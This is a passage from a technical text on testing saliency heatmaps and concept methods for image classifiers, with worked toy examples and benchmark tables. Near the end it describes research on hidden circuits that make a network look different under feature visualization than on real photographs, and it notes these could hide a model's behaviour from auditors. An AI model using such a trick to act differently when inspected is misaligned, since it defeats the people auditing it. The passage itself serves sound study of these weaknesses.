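The full experiment covered three photo collections and 18 versions of the heatmap methods, with five networks trained on each of 540 altered data sets. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

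| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter, which uses no network | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, based on the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, based on the gradient | 10.41% |

At this level, the three basic methods did worse than random removal on all three collections. SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, networks reached 65.02% accuracy when the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, compared with 66.65% on complete images and 38.12% after random removal.

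SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad use the same noisy copies of the image as SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. Both therefore ignore the sign, which explains a small part of the difference in results, because ranking by signed values puts strongly negative pixels last. Squaring a single heatmap made the basic methods slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the rest, but noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

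A new network can easily overcome the removal of scattered pixels, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A heatmap may therefore do badly because it is grainy rather than wrong. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides some evidence for this. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps removed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to blurriness.

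Another problem with ROAR is that it tests retrained networks, not the network that the heatmap is supposed to explain. In the collection where every horse photograph has a source tag and no other photograph does, a new network can learn to recognize horses if the tags are removed, or tags if the horses are removed. Accuracy is 100% either way, so ROAR cannot show which ranking is right. Yet the original two-region classifier gives a tag alone a score of 0.9, which is above the 0.7 threshold for classifying an image as a horse, and gives a horse alone only 0.6.

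Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can keep accuracy high, and recommend testing several levels of removal to find where it drops. In the horse collection, that drop would show that the horse and the tag can replace each other, but not which of them the original classifier relied on. ROAR measures where the images contain information about the label, so it is unsuitable for finding shortcuts. It also takes so much computation that *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* used it only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

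### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image fixed and replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, working from the output down to the first layer. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap stays the same, it does not depend on what the network has learned.

A second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

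The results with random weights were as follows.

| Method | Effect on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object still visible, but signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation, alone or multiplied by Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The absolute values remained correlated with the original ones, while the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which don't depend on the weights. Someone who looks only at brightness could therefore mistake a heatmap from a randomized network for an explanation.

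In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel explain why Guided Backpropagation hardly changes. They prove that in a simple convolutional network with many random filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

A small example shows how this happens. Take an image patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0, and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, and the class score adds the output of one copy and subtracts the output of the other. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch. In the ordinary gradient, their copies cancel and the result is (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signals, so one copy of each remains:

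(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

This is the original patch, only brighter. If another class added the copies that this one subtracts and subtracted those that this one adds, it would get the same picture.

The proof covers random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained network. Guided Backpropagation produced almost identical pictures for several randomly chosen classes when applied to a photograph of a tabby cat.

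### Can the randomization test mislead?

A heatmap can also stay the same for a good reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so we can learn little about the method from similar heatmaps.

They therefore designed tasks in which the heatmaps for a trained and a random network should differ. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, highlighting both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

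This result weakens the case for rejecting Guided Backpropagation outright, but it does not show that the method can distinguish between classes, because the baboon was irrelevant to every label in the task. When both objects matter to some class, as in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes are still nearly identical. The method may be able to show which parts of an image the network uses without showing which class each part supports.

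Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. Several of them also developed LRP, which ranks low on it. When they blurred the regions each method ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which is nearly the opposite of the randomization test's ranking.

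They give two reasons. One is that the test favors noisy heatmaps. It often compares heatmaps with a similarity measure that depends on how they vary together, and two independent noise images do not vary together. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage.

The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves some of the network's computation intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the class scores. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap should then also remain similar.

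Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but recommend using it only to decide whether the weights affect the heatmap at all. This limit is sensible because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent the decision. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its heatmaps change when the weights are random and takes this as a sign that they show what the model really sees, but the change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights.

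Guided Backpropagation's success in the blurring test also needs careful interpretation. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a method that partly reproduces the image will mark the object's edges and textures. Blurring these would probably lower the score even if the method used no information about the class. A developer needs both tests and a comparison of the heatmaps for two classes.

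### Images with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by generating the images themselves. *FunnyBirds* (2023) is a collection of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and researchers know exactly which pixels show each part. A program can draw the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey square or other filler. If this lowers the classifier's score more than removing the tail does, the heatmap should give the beak more weight than the tail. *FunnyBirds* also ensures that removing a part never turns a bird into another valid species.

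Knowing how the images were made does not show what a network learned from them. A network might recognize a species by its tail alone, even though the wings would also have been enough. Researchers have to remove parts to find out what the network uses, and this has the same problem as occlusion when one cue can replace another. A method that works on drawn birds may also fail on cluttered photographs.

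In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tried to control what the network learns as well. Their models answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as whether there is a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. In one set of training images, red circles also appear in the wrong places, so a model has to check the position. In the other, they appear only in the right place, so a model can succeed by looking for any red circle. Two models with the same architecture, one trained on each set, should receive different explanations, but widely used explanation methods failed to tell them apart. These models combine images with text, so the result does not directly apply to image classifiers, but the same design would work for them.

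### Pointing games and the August 2026 benchmark

For ordinary photographs, many studies check whether the heatmap falls on the object named by the class. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies inside a box drawn around the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the object's outline.

Both versions measure localization, which can conflict with faithfulness. In the two-region classifier, the Shapley values are 0.35 for the horse and 0.65 for the tag. A heatmap of these values peaks on the tag, so it fails the pointing game, and its energy score is 0.35. A heatmap that put all the relevance on the horse would score perfectly in both versions but hide the classifier's reliance on the tag.

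The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues gives the broadest recent comparison, though the same caution applies. It covers 13 methods and eight networks, from the convolutional ResNet-50 to several kinds of vision transformer, all tested on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of hits in the pointing game and the second is the share of energy inside the outline.

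| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

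A random point has a hit rate of 61% because the boxes cover more than half of the average image. A random heatmap would have 18% of its energy inside the outline. One could not predict from Grad-CAM's nearly perfect result on ResNet-50 that it would fail on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives to weight each position, fails even on the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

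The pointing game also overstates good results. For Swin-B, Grad-CAM's peak was inside the box in every photograph, but only about half of the heatmap's energy was on the object. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of energy inside the object's outline for only six of the 13 methods, all based on gradients or class activation maps. None of the six exceeded 0.60 across all eight networks, but this limit may not hold for RISE or LIME.

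How well a method does on one network only weakly predicts how well it does on another. When the benchmark ranked the methods by their pointing-game results, the correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17, so a developer who chooses a method because it did well on ResNet-50 has little reason to expect the same on a newer design.

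The benchmark also measured how much heatmaps change when the image changes slightly. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its heatmaps were almost flat. Stability has no value by itself, because a heatmap that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

The program's main test of faithfulness gave no usable ranking of the methods. The program hides 224 pixels at a time, records how much the score changes, and checks whether that change correlates with the heatmap values of the hidden pixels. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no reliable difference between the methods.

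The settings probably contributed to this. The hidden pixels make up less than half a percent of the image, and the program repeated the step only 20 times per image instead of the software's default of 100. Correlations between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers typically vary by about 0.23 around zero, which is close to the variation between images in the benchmark. The benchmark also removed the signs of all heatmap values before testing, which disadvantages methods that show evidence against a class.

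The comparison as a whole has other limits. Nishankar and colleagues ran the random methods with a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices, so the results do not show how much they would vary between runs. The networks also differ in both design and size, from about 9 million to 88 million adjustable numbers. Most importantly, the methods differ most clearly in localization, which measures where the heatmaps fall. A separate test is needed to show whether the classifier used the regions they highlight.

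### A protocol for a single heatmap

A developer can combine the cheaper tests before relying on a heatmap. None of the following steps requires retraining except the last.

1. **Check the total.** If the method promises that the values add up to a score or a difference between scores, compare the two numbers.
2. **Change the class and the weights.** Compute the heatmap for another plausible class, and again for a network with random weights. Compare signed values, not just brightness. If the heatmap hardly changes although the scores do, discard it.
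3. **Hide the top regions.** Use at least two fillers, and compare the fall in the score with the fall for random regions of the same size and number. If the heatmap beats random regions with only one filler, the filler may be responsible.
4. **Hide regions that look unimportant.** Test them alone and together with the highlighted ones. A gradient heatmap of the two-region classifier is empty when both regions are visible, but hiding the tag lowers the score by 0.4.
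5. **Repeat the calculation.** For methods that use random masks or noise, change the seed and ignore differences that do not persist.
6. **Plant a known cue.** Add a small mark to most training images of one class and train a copy of the network on them. Confirm that the copy depends on the mark by removing it from test images, then check whether the method highlights it. Use the same network design as in the real application, since a method that finds the mark in a ResNet-50 may miss it in an EfficientViT.

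## What a heatmap cannot show

Several heatmaps of the same decision can pass the tests in the protocol and still assign different values to the same region. In a non-linear classifier, "how much did this region matter?" has more than one meaning, and each method measures one of them. The table lists the values for the two-region classifier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.6h − 0.9t), when both the horse and the tag are visible.

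| Method | Horse, tag | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | How fast does the score change if a region fades slightly? |
| SmoothGrad (noise 0.5) | 0.11, 0.16 | What is the average of that rate over noisy copies of the image? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.4, 0.6 | How much does each region add if both fade in together? |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.4, 0.6 | How much of the change in each neuron, compared with the baseline, comes from each region? |
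| Basic LRP | 0, 0 | How much of the score reaches each region on the way back through this particular network? |
| Occlusion | 0.1, 0.4 | How far does the score fall if only this region disappears? |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | 0.35, 0.65 | How much does uncovering the region add, averaged over both orders? |
| Shapley values, if horses and tags always occur together | 0.25, 0.25 | How much does seeing the region reveal about the score? |
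| LIME, with more weight on similar images | 0.27, 0.57 | Which linear model best fits the scores of images like this one? |
| RISE | 0.8, 0.95 | What is the average score when the region is visible? |
| Smallest mask | Hide both, or keep the tag | Which regions must go to destroy the score, or stay to keep it? |

All of these values are correct, but a reader can easily use one where a value from another row is needed. A developer who wants to know whether painting over the tag would change the decision needs the occlusion value. The score falls by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the decision would change. Subtracting the tag's Shapley value of 0.65 would give a score of 0.35, which the classifier doesn't produce for any combination of visible and hidden regions.

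Even the name of a method may not settle the question. The table has two rows for Shapley values, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) notes that many versions exist despite the uniqueness theorem, because they use the model and the training data differently. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the image with, which path to follow between the two, which altered images count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They want studies to report these choices along with the heatmap.

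The methods disagree because the classifier is non-linear. When only the horse is visible, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed baseline all give 0.6 to the horse and 0 to the tag, because the ReLU does not switch off between the baseline and that image. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a general version of this for smooth classifiers: if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and assigns zero to unused inputs, its values equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how strongly the classifier curves. With both regions visible, the gradient is zero, so the remainder accounts for all of the 0.4 and 0.6.

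No method removes this problem. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats an explanation as a simple model that approximates the classifier in some neighbourhood of the image. It proves that an explanation accurate in one neighbourhood will do badly in another, unless the same kind of simple model can approximate the classifier everywhere. The gradient of the two-region classifier is exact for small changes, but extending it to the fully masked image gives a predicted score of 1 instead of 0.

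### How practitioners deal with disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often find that the results disagree. The interviewees counted results as disagreeing when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable.

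Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For images, they explained the predictions of a ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions outlined by people, and their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad rank individual pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.001.

LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to randomly masked images, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Two heatmaps can also highlight the same horse while ranking its thousands of pixels in unrelated orders, so a correlation near zero may overstate how different they look to a person.

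Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, 36% had no way to resolve them, and 14% used a measure such as faithfulness. The group is small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying, because someone who expects a horse classifier to look at horses would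 choose a heatmap that hides its use of the tag.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make a new model easier to explain, but it does not show which explanation of an existing model to believe. Methods can also agree on a wrong explanation, as when the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM all give 0 to both regions of the two-region classifier.

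Retraining can change the heatmap as well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of 0.52 between the heatmaps of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Such a difference may reflect a real difference in what the networks rely on. If horses and tags always occur together, one network can learn to rely on the horse and another on the tag. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of all features can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining.

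When explanations disagree, an organization can choose the one that suits it. Sarpong and Commey note that people can even alter explanations while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

### The same heatmap for opposite behaviour

A feature can have a large positive value even if weakening it slightly would not lower the score, though many readers assume it would. Integrated Gradients gives the tag a value of 0.6, but the score stays at 1 until the tag has faded from 1 to about 0.44.

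Other classifiers with the same heatmap behave differently. In the table, r(t) rises evenly from 0 to 0.7 as t goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 0.6 at t = 1.

| Classifier | Integrated Gradients (horse, tag) | Score with tag at 1 | Score with tag at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-region classifier | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4h + 0.6t | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.4h + r(t) | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 1.1 |

Weakening the tag leaves the score unchanged in the first classifier, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell which of the three classifiers it came from.

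Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a general result. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the score of the image and the average score of the baseline.
- Linearity: if the classifier is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole classifier.
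- A rich class of models: the classifier could behave in any of the ways in question near the image, and could be any of a wide range of piecewise linear functions further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The baseline must also include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

Suppose that a user wants to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as a score that rises with a feature and a score that falls. Let p be the user's lowest probability of being right for any classifier of the first kind, and q the lowest for any classifier of the second kind. The theorem states that, if the user relies only on the attributions,

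p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a user can't guarantee a better result than guessing. The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients and SHAP because both are complete and linear.

The proof uses the same construction as the last two rows of the table. It lets the classifier behave in any way near the image, then adds a slope between there and the baseline to bring the total difference to the required number. Both classifiers in those rows are sums of separate functions for the horse and the tag, so every complete and linear method must assign 0.4 to the horse and 0.6 to the tag.

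This worst-case result leaves open whether the heatmap of a trained network is informative, because training does not produce arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on three collections of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect, or whether there would be a sizeable effect at all. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on tables of data. The experiment supports the theorem for single pixels but is weaker evidence about whole regions, which are what most people look at in a heatmap.

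The theorem does not apply to linear classifiers, whose attributions do reveal their behaviour. It also does not apply to small enough changes, for which the gradient is reliable because it does not depend on a distant baseline. The gradient of 0 for the tag correctly predicts that fading the tag slightly will have no effect, although the same value looked like a failure when the aim was to divide up the score.

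The most general solution is to run the classifier on the changed images. For the two-region classifier, one run with the tag at 0.9 is enough. Many more runs are needed when many features can change together. For a classifier whose score changes at a limited rate, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether it is sensitive to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. They conclude that users should first define their task precisely and then test for it directly.

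*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from informative ones. An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still add nothing to the prediction itself. It is informative only if it narrows down how the classifier might behave.

### Features that help without being evidence

The theorem concerns what a heatmap reveals about the classifier. Using a heatmap to learn about the data raises a separate problem, because it can highlight suppressors, which are features that improve a prediction without carrying any information about the class.

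Suppose a classifier distinguishes white horses (y = 1) from dark ones (y = −1) using two measurements. The brightness of the coat, x₁ = y + n, depends on both the horse's colour y and the light n. The brightness of the ground, x₂ = n, depends only on the light. Both are measured relative to an average photograph, where they are 0. The perfect classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals y.

| White horse in | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of coat | Contribution of ground | Score |
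|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (n = 3) | 4 | 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
| Shade (n = −2) | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 1 |

Because the classifier is linear, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed baseline all give these contributions. In sunlight the ground appears to be evidence against a white horse, and in shade it appears to be evidence for one. But the ground alone carries no information about the horse's colour. It is a suppressor, which the classifier uses only to cancel out the effect of the light.

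Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how much weight a suppressor gets when the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂,

where c is the correlation of the noise, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. With c = 0.8 and s₁ twice as large as s₂, the ratio is −1.6, so the useless feature gets a larger weight than the informative one. According to Haufe and colleagues, the methods that credit suppressors include LRP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as well.

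Hiding the highlighted features does not expose the problem. Replacing the ground in the shaded photograph with its average value of 0 lowers the score from 1 to −1, and the classifier mistakes the white horse for a dark one. A faithfulness test would therefore confirm that the ground is important.

An older method called Pattern avoids this by computing the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output. If white and dark horses are equally common and the light does not depend on the horse, Pattern gives the coat a score of 1 and the ground a score of 0. Haufe and colleagues report that extensions of Pattern to non-linear models have done well in tests on artificial data. But covariance has the opposite weakness. If horses and tags always occur together, Pattern gives the horse region a non-zero score even when the classifier uses only the tag.

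### True to the model or to the data

Critics and defenders of attribution methods draw different conclusions from suppressors. Haufe and colleagues argue that using heatmaps to check models against expert knowledge, find new scientific relationships or choose interventions assumes that highlighted features are related to the class. An expert who saw the ground highlighted might reject a perfect classifier. The critics therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give importance only to features statistically related to the class.

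Defenders can reply that +4 and −3 correctly describe what the classifier computes. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the classifier uses the ground. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes explanations that are true to the model, which credit only the features the model uses, from explanations that are true to the data, which may also credit features correlated with those. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. They found that one version of Shapley values worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery.

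Explanations that are true to the data in this sense can still assign importance to suppressors. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, Shapley values that account for the correlations give about 0.71 to the coat and 0.29 to the ground for the white horse in sunlight. The ground receives a share because it provides information about the horse once the brightness of the coat is known, even though it provides none on its own.

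The defenders are right about the computation, but many readers want to know something else, as the critics say. The critics' requirement that highlighted features be statistically related to the class is not enough to find shortcuts either. If only horse photographs have a source tag, a method that highlights the tag meets the requirement. Wilming and colleagues note that heatmaps don't distinguish a misleading cue like this tag from a suppressor, although a developer would want to remove the cue and might want to keep the suppressor.

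Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what users need to know, instead of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. They propose defining that need formally, designing a method to meet it, and then checking the method both mathematically and on data with known answers. They expect this to produce several definitions of a correct explanation, because a regulator, a doctor and a developer need different information.

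### Why this class and not another

A standard heatmap also leaves out the alternative the user has in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that users often want a contrast, such as why a network chose "sports car" and not "convertible". The relevant features also depend on how fine the distinction is. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

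Suppose that the two-region classifier also computes a "donkey" score of 0.5h, where h now stands for the animal in the picture.

| Explained quantity | Animal | Tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| "Donkey" score | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Horse" minus "donkey" | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the ordinary Integrated Gradients heatmap, which explains only the "horse" score, the animal counts towards "horse". A user can instead explain the difference between the "horse" and "donkey" scores. In that heatmap the animal counts slightly towards "donkey", and only the tag raises "horse" above "donkey".

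Comparing the heatmaps for two classes by eye often doesn't show why a network favoured one over the other. *CASE* (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in heatmaps for a network's two most likely classes. Grad-CAM and a related method frequently failed to distinguish between the classes, especially on two common families of convolutional networks. Existing faithfulness tests can miss this because they usually track the score of only one class. Elisha and colleagues propose hiding the regions that supposedly favour one class over another and measuring how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes.

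### Where, but not what

Even a faithful heatmap for the right contrast gives only a location. If it highlights a wheel, the network may have responded to the round shape, the black colour of the tyre or the texture of the rubber. Hiding the wheel doesn't reveal which, because it removes all three at once.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes this problem for bird species. The heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical and do not show whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or shape. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the centre of the transformer's heatmap lay inside the box around the bird in 93.4% of test images, but the heatmap also did not show which features of the bird the network had used.

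Sometimes even the location of the evidence is of little use. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that distinguish generated pictures from photographs. These classifiers rely on a statistical texture spread across the picture, so a heatmap has no compact object to highlight. To describe such evidence, or to tell whether a classifier used a wheel's shape or its colour, a method has to examine the features that the network computes between the pixels and the score.

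## Finding the concepts a classifier uses

To learn more than which parts of an image affected a decision, researchers search the network's internal activity for concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped" or "wheel". A concept may correspond to one neuron or to a pattern of activity across many.

### Images that excite a single neuron

In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat a filter and its feature map as one neuron, or unit. The simplest way to study a unit is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. If they all show wheels, the unit may be a wheel detector. But the photographs may have several things in common, and a viewer can easily be wrong about which one activates the unit. One unit, for example, turned out to respond to the grass in the background.

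Feature visualization creates a new image instead. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size. Additional constraints make the result look more natural. For the output unit of the class "feather", the image might show feathers.

Such images can be completely misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. They combined a feather unit F, a donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images:

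B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

A circuit can be added to a network so that a unit's output follows one signal for photographs and a different one during feature visualization. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network, reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different technique gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor.

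Ordinary networks contain no such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared each layer's activity for a class's visualization with its activity for photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization for "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs than photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

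Visualizations also have a mathematical limit, because even a perfect one shows only where a unit's activation is highest. Suppose the activation depends on a single number x between 0 and 1. The twentieth power of x and the twentieth root of x both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is almost 0 and the second is about 0.97. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, a user who knows the maximum and minimum cannot even predict which of the two a new image's activation will be closer to. They recommend visualizations for exploring ideas, not for confirming them.

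### Matching neurons with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a collection of images in which 1,197 concepts are labelled, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Their method names a unit as follows:

1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
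3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is marked, labelled or both, summed over the collection.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest ratio, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 500, and 100 pixels belong to both. The ratio is 100/1,400, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 90% of its marked areas lie outside the wheels.

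For the last convolutional layer of a network that recognizes places, raters still found 71% of the automatic names appropriate, compared with 91% of names written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and the collection had few labels for the simple patterns in early layers.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts match individual units better than they match arbitrary mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, which turns each unit into a mixture of the originals without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training therefore aligns some concepts with single units, although the network could classify just as well without this alignment.

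Many other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, described in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, or pattern of activity, and these directions overlap. Here is an example with two neurons and three concepts.

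| Concept in the patch | Neuron e₁ | Neuron e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Feather | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first neuron responds to both wheels and stripes, so neither name fits it. The two activations together still distinguish the three concepts, and are ambiguous only if a wheel and a feather appear in the same patch, which is rare.

### Testing a concept chosen in advance

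If concepts are directions, a user can look for the direction of a particular concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", it proceeds as follows:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
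2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the boundary, and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activity and h is the "zebra" score as a function of that activity. S is the rate at which the score changes as the activity moves towards "striped".
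5. Calculate the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

In the two-neuron example, the vector for stripes is about (0.7, 0.7). If the "zebra" score is e₁ + e₂, its gradient is (1, 1) and S is about 1.4. If the "car" score is e₁ − e₂, its gradient is (1, −1) and S is 0. The network represents stripes, but they affect only the "zebra" score.

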